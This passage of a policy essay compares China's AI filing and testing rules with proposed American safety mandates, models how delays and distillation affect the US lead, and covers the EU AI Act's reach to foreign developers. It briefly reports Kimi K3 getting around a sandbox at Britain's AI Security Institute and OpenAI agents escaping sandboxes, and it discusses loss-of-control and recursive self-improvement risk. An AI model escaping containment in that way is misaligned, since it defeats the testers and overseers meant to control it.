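The 2023 measures matter most. They apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a "dual filing", in which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must file it, while one that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register. AppInChina, which sells help with entering the Chinese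 market, lists 988 filed services by the end of June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 four months earlier, so regulators added about 48 a month.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that registration usually takes two to five months from filing. The wait Amodei proposes is about as long, but it would delay a model's use in research, not its public launch.

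The technical standard, TC260-003, sets out what the security assessment involves. The version now in force is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Before collecting data from a website or other source, a developer must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It must repeat the check after collection and then filter all the data. Assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images and so on) by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. The developer must also inspect the model regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make it misbehave.

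The model itself is then tested on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all of them. Developers also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive topic. Once the service is public, the developer must monitor it, suspend users who keep entering prohibited material, and arrange a new assessment after an important update.

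This standard is formally voluntary. Of the four main standards for generative AI, only the one on labelling is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). But a company that needs the CAC to accept its filing has an obvious reason to follow a standard that supports filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu also helped to draft it.

### Beside the American proposals

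In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that American law require frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency with power to act. The table compares these proposals, and the audits and waiting period Amodei wants, with what China requires.

| Duty | Proposed for American frontier developers | China | Overlap |
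|---|---|---|---|
| Check before public release | Safety tests and agency oversight | Security assessment and filing | In procedure, not in subject |
| Biological weapons | Tests | No named test | None |
| Offensive cyber skills | Tests | No named test | None |
| Loss of control | Tests | Safeguards for agents, but no test of capability | Partial |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Mostly self-assessment, with official advice to add third-party checks | Partial |
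| AI that improves AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Official warning, no duty | None |
| Publishing risks | Compulsory | Summary of the model and its limits; disclosure of risks and incidents planned | Partial |
| Political content and training data | Not included | Filtering, tests and refusals | China only |
| Labels on AI output | Not included | Compulsory | China only |

The Chinese tests are demanding, but their list of 31 risks does not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Eight of the risks come under "socialist core values", nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A regulator could perhaps stretch "promotion of terrorism" or "other content prohibited by laws" to cover instructions for making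 a pathogen. Even then, a model that gave a prohibited answer one time in ten would pass, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for weapons.

The Chinese system also starts too late to cover much of what worries Amodei. ChinaTalk points out that the registry leaves out companies' internal use of AI, non-public research and overseas operations, and generally doesn't show model updates. A Chinese developer could therefore spend months using an unreleased model to build a stronger one without filing anything.

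Current American law is not much stricter on these points. California and New York impose publication duties that China does not, but neither state makes a company file a chatbot before the public can use it. A Chinese company now faces more legal steps than an American one when launching an ordinary product at home.

### What the rules cost, and where

Chinese law does regulate AI developers, and some observers think these burdens are heavy enough to make the "unregulated rival" largely a myth. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, a law firm commentary, supports this view. It describes Chinese compliance as affecting a model's architecture and training data as well as the controls added after launch. Filtering costs money, and developers lose sales while they wait months for registration.

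But most of this burden falls inside China, where it applies to all developers alike. American developers hardly compete for the Chinese public because, as MoFo Tech explains, only a China-based entity can file an algorithm, and strict data and content rules make a broad public service impractical. The registry does not apply outside China, where the two countries' companies do compete. Wu found in *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace* that Chinese executives regard the rules at home as a clear baseline, and that their problems tend to begin abroad, where rules differ by country.

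Chinese developers pay to filter data during training, so they bear that cost even for models used abroad. It can't have been crippling, because they have stayed within months of the American frontier while complying with China's rules.

The export rule of October 2026 could matter more to American companies. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list and immediately required companies to register any export of them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft covers the core technology of models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Running such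 a model for customers on foreign servers would count as an export.

The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. One consultant quoted in the report sees the list as covering industries in which China has a growing edge. Safety and protecting that edge may both be real motives. If officials refused many export licences, competition from China would weaken without any action from Washington. But the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises streamlined procedures for other open-source exports. Many foreign customers use open-source models, so the effect may be modest.

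### What regulators enforce

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), two researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese rules mostly control content, and that Beijing has so far seen model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the army's crushing of the Tiananmen protests on 4 June 1989. Researchers who download a copy of a model and remove its basic filters still find the official line in its answers. This is what one would expect if developers do filter their training data, and it is better evidence of compliance than any count of filings.

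Kimi K3 is willing to help with offensive cyber work. Its developer, Moonshot, operates under the same filing system as DeepSeek, but nothing on the list of 31 risks required it to teach the model to refuse such work. In August Kimi K3 also got around a sandbox, a closed testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox in July, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

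Companies also respond quickly to rules about how people use their products. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in December 2025 China proposed rules to keep chatbots from drawing children into content that encourages gambling, violence or other harmful behaviour. The final rules on human-like services took effect in July 2026, and that month the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents as the date approached. The two are among China's largest technology companies, and their willingness to give up a product feature suggests that they do not ignore regulators.

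Enforcement looks weaker where it requires technical testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Developers were already supposed to look for backdoors under the national standard, so he was in effect conceding that nobody regularly checked whether they did. The American translators of the standard also doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers. A high number of filings does not show that enforcement is strict, because it leaves out the applications that officials rejected and does not indicate how closely they read the rest.

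The evidence therefore supports the view that China's AI safety rules are a form of content control. Chinese regulators can change what a model will discuss and what a company will sell to the public, but they do not yet appear to test for the capabilities that an American mandate would target.

### Frontier risk in Chinese policy

Wong and Fedasiuk's description fits the binding rules better than recent official thinking. The Straits Times traces how that thinking has changed through the governance frameworks that a standards committee writes under the CAC's guidance. The 2024 version did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control. President Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

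The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and that progress might outrun human prediction and control. This is close to Amodei's reason for wanting a waiting period. OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* finds in the framework all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss, along with threats to state ideology and even foreign export controls. But the framework's measures are recommendations, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes them, so a developer that ignores them breaks no law.

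China's rules on AI agents are the closest to becoming binding. The May 2026 policy named "operational loss of control" as a risk, and China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

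In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments from a national industry alliance, including a promise to have testers try to make their models misbehave. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had gone further that May at the AI summit in Seoul, where it joined Western developers in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set limits. Anthropic has since dropped a similar pledge. Chinese developers face the same commercial pressure to abandon voluntary promises as American ones, and probably more, since they have less revenue.

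A general AI law could change how China's rules compare with those elsewhere. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published a proposed text the month before. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and that the rules would extend to data and computing power. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* presents Wang's announcement as a response to fears about loss of control.

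Wang did not announce mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities or a limit on using AI to build AI. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to give companies room to make mistakes, so even a strict law might not bind developers until some time after it passed.

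## How much of its lead would a country lose by slowing its own developers?

Chinese law does not yet require the tests and waiting periods that American legislators are discussing, so for now an American mandate would slow only American developers. Opponents of a mandate often treat that as decisive. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, quotes David Sacks saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month of delay matters.

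Months matter with a lead of that size. But a mandate shortens a country's lead only by the time the required work takes, minus any time its followers also lose. Some of the duties under discussion take a few days. Chinese developers also learn a lot from American models, so if the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would probably slow down somewhat too.

### What light duties cost

Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of light duties on AI developers. It covers the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill. These require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules they set for their models' behaviour, protect whistleblowers, and test whether a model could help someone hack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. If it could, they must tell the government.

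Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and chip tracking, which he expected safety campaigners to ask for next.

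Alexander compared this with America's advantage in computing power, which he put at ten to one and estimated was worth a lead of one to two years. If rules make training 2% more expensive, the ratio falls to about 9.8 to one. If equal multiples of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, the loss is log(10/9.8) ÷ log(10), or just under 1% of the lead, which is three to six days.

Alexander's figures could be far off without changing the conclusion much. He supposed that a rule cost ten times his estimate and that there were ten such rules. Costs would then rise by a factor of 2.6 and the advantage would fall to about four to one, which on the same assumption means losing five to ten months. He granted that this might decide a close race, but he saw nothing that expensive in the concrete demands. A more serious weakness is that the method counts every duty as an expense, and even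 a rich company can't shorten a 90-day wait by spending more.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that oversight slows developers much. He reports that companies find well-designed governance streamlines their work, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He says uncertain liability delays developers more than clear rules do. As an example, he says environmental standards gave rise to Tesla and BYD without killing car manufacturers.

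Much of the research Alexander relies on concerns environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This supports his estimate for paperwork and testing but provides little evidence about a waiting period, because a car maker can meet an environmental rule by designing a cleaner engine, while an AI developer can't use engineering to shorten a required 90-day wait.

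Abiri also argues that a lead gained through deregulation would not last, because the gap in test scores between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Measured in time, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Each advantage lasts a few months, and American developers have kept replacing it with a new one. So Abiri is right that the weeks a country gains by dropping a rule give it no lasting lead, but a country that slowed down permanently might stop replacing the advantages it loses.

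*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, makes the opposite case. ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which is 355 engineers working for a year. That was about half of 1% of Meta's staff of around 70,000 at the time. The Act is a competition law for large platforms and has no rules on AI safety.

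ITIF is more convincing on uneven coverage and on delay. The Act covers five American companies and one Chinese service, and Microsoft postponed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the Act required. A vague rule can hold up a product even when complying would be cheap. ITIF also says that Chinese rivals carry no comparable burden at home, but this overlooks the filings and data checks they face there.

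Under duties like those already in force, a country would probably lose days or at most a few weeks of its lead. Neither Abiri nor ITIF measures this loss directly for AI developers.

### A heavier duty

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 goes much further. Amodei calls it an early outline and bases it on five principles, which InfoCom describes in more detail. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from InfoCom's descriptions, since Amodei does not estimate costs.

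| Principle | What a developer would have to do | Likely cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks of models it sells, and of training and using models internally | Small, since staff can do it alongside other work |
| Testing and auditing | Accept tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Perhaps weeks before a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators the access an employee has | Small |
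| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones | Up to the full wait, for every such model |
| Pacing the frontier | Stop training or using a model if its capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up | No fixed limit |

States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable in court for harm it caused.

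The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models already improve nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

The last principle could reduce a country's lead the most. A block on training would presumably last until safeguards caught up, and nobody knows how long that would take. Moving staff to safety work would also slow developers. Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and InfoCom reports that more than 100 others will follow. Many of them would otherwise have been making models more capable.

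The delay from a speed limit is easier to estimate. Anthropic's voluntary limit is a 14-day wait, which the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI from the start of self-improvement to a critical level, an assumption he calls optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Six of the two-to-three-month waits Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, about twice the American lead.

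This simple calculation overstates the loss, because the company keeps working while it waits. Anthropic's promise covers only the new model, so its researchers can still use the previous one, run experiments and prepare the next training run, and the company can sell the new model in the meantime. It loses only the extra help its researchers would have got from using the new model instead of the slightly older one.

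Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a 90-day wait with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 81 days with the new one, so it loses nine days. Over six such waits, it would lose less than two months. If the company had to work without any AI, it would lose 45 days in each wait.

So how much of its lead a country loses under the rule depends on how much better each model is at research than the one before. The country loses little by waiting when progress between generations is modest, but it would lose a lot if a new model suddenly made research much faster, which is also when Amodei thinks a wait is most necessary.

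### What Chinese developers get from American ones

The answer also depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways a developer can make up for a shortage of computing power: inventing better methods than its richer rivals, reproducing their methods, or training on the output of their models. Epoch thinks only inventing better methods gives a poorer developer a real chance of overtaking its rivals.

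Distillation, which means training on another model's output, has become more useful as training methods have changed. Developers have nearly exhausted the text on the internet, and American companies now depend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that reinforcement learning takes more than half of these companies' computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

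A follower can skip much of the trial and error by training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, points out that a developer can also choose which skills to copy through the questions it asks. Hindustan Times reports that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months.

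Followers get other help too. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where riding close behind someone reduces wind resistance. Training data and practice environments that the leaders bought at a premium often sell for much less a few months later. Followers also read the leaders' research posts, pick up ideas from people in the industry, and sometimes steal secrets.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead over China by about 6.5 months, and ChinaTalk sets out the reasoning. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves a lead close to the one that Epoch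 measures.

Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, as if Chinese developers had four times as many chips. Epoch reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence: distillation can probably stretch computing power several-fold, though not tenfold. For example, the open model Olmo 3 used distillation, among other techniques, to beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely on experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model.

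The result is sensitive to the 16-to-1 ratio of computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, or about five to one. Converted to time at the same rate, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about seven and a half months. That is nearly the observed lead, so it would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. National totals include chips that do other work, and a model's quality depends on how much computing power one developer can bring together, so the higher ratio is probably the better one. But that ratio is a guess about companies that don't publish their chip counts, and War on the Rocks warns that it would be hard to separate distillation's effect from other factors.

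Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together narrow the gap by somewhat more than 6.5 months.

### A formula for the lead

What would happen to the lead if American developers slowed down? Write *L* for the lead in months (in the payoff tables the letter stood for a company's loss to its foreign rival). Let *n* be the number of delays, *d* the months of progress that a leading developer loses in each, and *f* the share of each delay that the followers lose too. The new lead is

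*L* − *n*(1 − *f*)*d*.

As an illustration, take a lead of seven months and delays that cost three months each.

| Number of delays | Lead if followers lose nothing (*f* = 0) | Lead if followers lose half (*f* = 0.5) | Lead if followers lose as much (*f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 | 7 |

After three delays, Chinese developers are two months ahead if they kept their pace, or two and a half months behind if they lost half as much time as the Americans. The leader can lose *L* ÷ (1 − *f*) months in total before its lead disappears, where *L* is its initial lead in months and *f* is the time its followers lose as a fraction of the time it loses. That limit is seven months in the first case and 14 in the second.

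Amodei's first essay uses the first case, in which Chinese progress is independent of American progress. Qian quotes Amodei's argument that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This assumption is cautious for someone who fears losing the lead, but Amodei also blames distillation for much of China's progress.

The length of a legal wait is only an upper limit on *d*. If a 90-day wait delays progress by nine days, as in the example above, three such waits shorten the lead by 27 days even if Chinese developers lose no time.

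The value of *f* depends on how copying works, so the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers half of the lead isn't enough to show that *f* is 0.5. If copying recovers half of whatever lead the leader's chips would give it, a three-month delay for American developers cuts their underlying lead from 13 months to 10 and their visible lead from 6.5 to 5. Chinese developers lose 1.5 months, half as much as the Americans, so *f* is 0.5. If copying is instead worth a fixed 6.5 months, the same delay cuts the visible lead from 6.5 months to 3.5. Chinese developers lose no time, so *f* is zero.

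The fixed version eventually breaks down, because a follower can draw level with the leader by copying but cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. To pull ahead, Chinese developers would have to make up the whole 13 months with their own chips and ideas. If the Institute's figures are right, the −2 in the table is therefore too pessimistic. After the Americans had lost nine months, Chinese developers would at worst have drawn level, and without copying they would still be four months behind.

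In practice *f* probably starts low and rises. A developer seven months behind can still learn from American models already released, so the first months of a slowdown would hardly affect it. The lack of new models would affect it more as it got closer. If so, the leader loses more of its lead from the first months of delay than from later ones, and the followers' dependence offsets less of the loss under a short mandate than under a long one.

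Chinese developers' dependence on American models also varies by skill. In ChinaTalk's view, they have copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on agentic coding. Code is useful to copy because a developer can check it by running it. Coding is also the skill in which Chinese models come closest to American ones, and in which their progress would slow most without new American models to copy.

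### Slowing the work or delaying the release

ChinaTalk compares two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the law limits what developers can use, such as computing power or AI for automating research. Amodei's proposed wait is of this kind. In the second, developers keep building as fast as before but spend longer testing new models for safety before releasing them to the public.

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to use up much but not all of the American lead. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before, so losing a large share of its chips sets a country back less than one might expect. On the Institute's figures, if American developers gave up half of their computing power, the ratio would fall from 16 to eight. That is one doubling, or a little over three months of the 13-month lead. If copying still closed half of the remaining gap, the visible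 lead would fall from 6.5 months to just under five.

Giving up half would be an enormous sacrifice, and no legislator is close to asking for it. The calculation assumes that the past relationship between chips and progress would hold during a mandate, which is uncertain if AI starts to do most of the research.

Delaying the release of models may hardly change a country's lead, because it also delays foreign developers' chance to learn from them. ChinaTalk's example assumes that distillation and the other forms of drafting are worth about six months to China. If American developers hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap might even widen once unreleased models are counted, since American developers would keep improving theirs in private.

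The formula counts a release delay once, however many models it covers. If every American model comes out three months after it is finished, each reaches customers three months late, but work on the next model continues on schedule, so the delays do not add up. But a delay before a model can help build its successor pushes back every later model as well, so the losses accumulate with each generation.

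A release delay can also shrink the lead customers see while widening the lead in the laboratory. If the lead between released models is seven months, and unreleased American models add ChinaTalk's two months, a three-month release delay with *f* = 0.5 sets Chinese developers back by a month and a half. The lead between released models then shrinks to 5.5 months, while the lead between the best models in existence grows from nine months to 10.5.

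That would reassure a government that cares about keeping the strongest systems at home, but it would be less welcome to a company that loses sales. As ChinaTalk admits, a release delay also doesn't slow the growth of AI's capabilities, so it doesn't address Amodei's worry about models that build better models inside the company.

### Evidence from late 2026

Nobody has seen how Chinese developers would respond to an American slowdown, but some of them lost part of their access to American technology in the autumn of 2026. American companies made their models harder to distil, and on 19 November the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres.

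The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of the new safeguards against distillation. Moonshot had been releasing a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that losing access to American models' output hurts the later stage of training, which improves an existing base model, while losing rented chips hurts the very large first stage that a new flagship needs.

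These reports come from anonymous people close to the companies, and Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. In the meantime, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older and much smaller model. It says GLM-5.4 performs like a model three or four times its size.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months. That is well short of the 13 months that the Institute's reasoning implies if copying stopped completely. Either the new barriers don't stop all copying, or Chinese developers have found substitutes, or they depended on American models less than the Institute thinks. Any of these would weaken a case that relies on a high *f*.

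The comparison is also imperfect because the safeguards cut off access, whereas a slowdown by American developers would leave the models already on sale available to copy. A slowdown would therefore affect a Chinese developer later and less sharply than the safeguards affected Z.ai.

Blocking distillation would change both terms of the formula, making the lead longer and the followers less dependent. Suppose copying now halves the American lead and a perfect block would stop it. If American developers then lost nine months, their lead would be four months with the block and two without it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation because it is plausibly a large source of Chinese capability that the United States might be able to cut off.

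### Could Chinese developers go on alone?

Chinese developers innovate as well as copy. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described a DeepSeek design that reduces the computation and memory a model needs, which Z.ai and others have adopted, and a Moonshot design that lets a model handle up to a million tokens of text at much lower cost. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, writes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that "there is real innovation going on" and that distillation does not explain everything.

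Epoch also reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would not need to do this if they could simply reproduce American methods.

Some Chinese executives want to rely less on American models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, but a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, made a similar point in 2024, warning that China would otherwise "forever be a follower". An American slowdown, or a successful block on distillation, would give other Chinese developers the same incentive to rely less on American models.

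A shortage of chips could keep foreign developers from taking advantage of a slowdown. Epoch argues that most compute goes to experiments, so a developer with few chips tests fewer ideas, and that most of the important inventions of recent years came from companies with plenty of chips. Chinese efficiency improvements also spread to American developers, especially when the models are open, and improvements that both sides use don't narrow the gap.

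Extra talent does not seem to make up for a shortage of computing power. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, modelled a thousandfold increase in first-rate researchers with a fixed number of chips. Research became only about 25 times faster, because the researchers spent their time waiting for computing power. If that is roughly right, having two to four times as many good researchers as the United States would help China only slightly. No one has tested the model's result, but it is consistent with how companies spend. OpenAI spends about six times as much on computing power as on staff, according to the Project.

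The objection becomes stronger with time, because Chinese chips are improving. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls stayed weak, and later if they tightened. The United States would therefore probably lose less of its lead from a slowdown in 2027 than from the same slowdown in 2033.

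### Theft and self-improvement

The case for release delays depends on the held-back models staying inside the company. A longer delay gives spies more time to steal a finished model. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays within three to six months of the United States partly by stealing finished models and research secrets. If somebody stole a model during a six-month hold, a Chinese developer could be using it while American customers were still waiting.

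A mandate could make this more or less likely. Embedded evaluators would give more people inside access. But Alexander notes that California's law makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that no other political group had been as interested in such rules. He concludes that it is too early to say whether safety regulation would slow America down relative to China or speed it up.

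Self-improvement raises a different worry, that small leads might compound. If AI makes research faster, the first company to build a better model also pulls away faster. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and the leader has it seven months before the follower. By the time the follower gets it, the leader is ahead by an amount of work that would have taken 14 months at the old speed.

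Suppose the leader instead waits three months before using the model for research, and works at the old speed until then. After seven months it has done three months of work at the old speed and four at double speed, which puts it 11 months of work ahead. That is three months less than it would have gained without the wait, but still more than its original lead of seven months. The follower would begin using such a model first only if the leader waited more than seven months.

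Epoch thinks self-improvement may widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same, because richer companies can run more copies of the best models to do their research. A Chinese developer with the same model would get less help from it. But self-improvement works against a leader whose model is stolen, because the law would make the leader wait before using the model to build a better one, while the thief could start at once with whatever chips it had.

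## Can a national law reach developers abroad?

A country that slowed its AI developers by law would lose less of its lead if the law also bound developers abroad. Governments routinely apply their laws to foreign companies. A Korean car maker, for example, has to meet American crash standards to sell cars in the United States. AI is harder to regulate this way because a developer can deliver a model over the internet, or publish it as a file that anyone can copy, without any physical presence in the country where people use it.

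### What connects a law to a foreign company

A government has the strongest hold over a foreign company that has offices, staff or bank accounts on its territory. It can fine the company and even regulate what it does elsewhere. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) gives the example of the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI. The law makes American companies produce their data wherever they keep it. Alibaba and ByteDance have staff and data centres in many countries, but other governments have much less leverage over a Chinese start-up with no foreign office.

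A law can also apply to whatever a company sells in the country, as crash standards for cars do. The loosest connection a law can rely on is an effect inside the country. For example, American and European competition authorities prosecute price-fixing agreements made anywhere in the world if those agreements raise prices in their own markets.

Most governments still start by regulating conduct on their own territory. Lancieri and colleagues explain that local rules are cheaper to enforce, and that when many countries regulate the same product from abroad, companies face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties.

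American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), foreign investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued under American securities law, because some of the alleged deception took place in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them, finding no clear sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. It held that the statute was concerned with share purchases in the United States. The Court also repeated that a general mention of "foreign commerce" in a definition is not a clear enough sign.

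If a company with engineers and servers in Beijing offers a chatbot to customers in Ohio, the offer takes place in the United States but the training takes place in China. Congress could therefore probably regulate the offer without special wording, but to regulate the training it would have to state explicitly that the law applies abroad.

### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the Union. A company that gives a model away in the course of business can still count as placing it on the market. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the provider of a model uploaded to an online repository is the developer that uploaded it,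 not the company that runs the repository.

The provider's obligations depend on whether the model is open and whether it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations.

| Model | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Technical documentation | Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports |
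|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-source, no systemic risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Closed, systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source, systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets people freely use, modify and share the model, and the developer publishes the model's weights and architecture. It does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so for the models that matter most here, publishing the weights does not reduce the developer's obligations.

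By a rough calculation, DeepSeek's V3 falls below the European threshold, but a model the size of Kimi K3 could exceed it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A model with 2 trillion parameters, roughly the scale of Kimi K3, would need about 2.6 × 10^25 operations if it had the same share active and trained on 40 trillion tokens. That is well over the threshold, before counting any reinforcement learning. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, which helps it reach developers who build capable models with few chips.

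The Act requires a foreign provider with no European office to appoint an authorised representative in writing before it places its model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for regulators, answers their questions in place of the provider if the regulators wish, and must resign and tell the Commission if the provider breaks the rules. This gives the Commission a contact in Europe but doesn't give it access to any of the developer's money.

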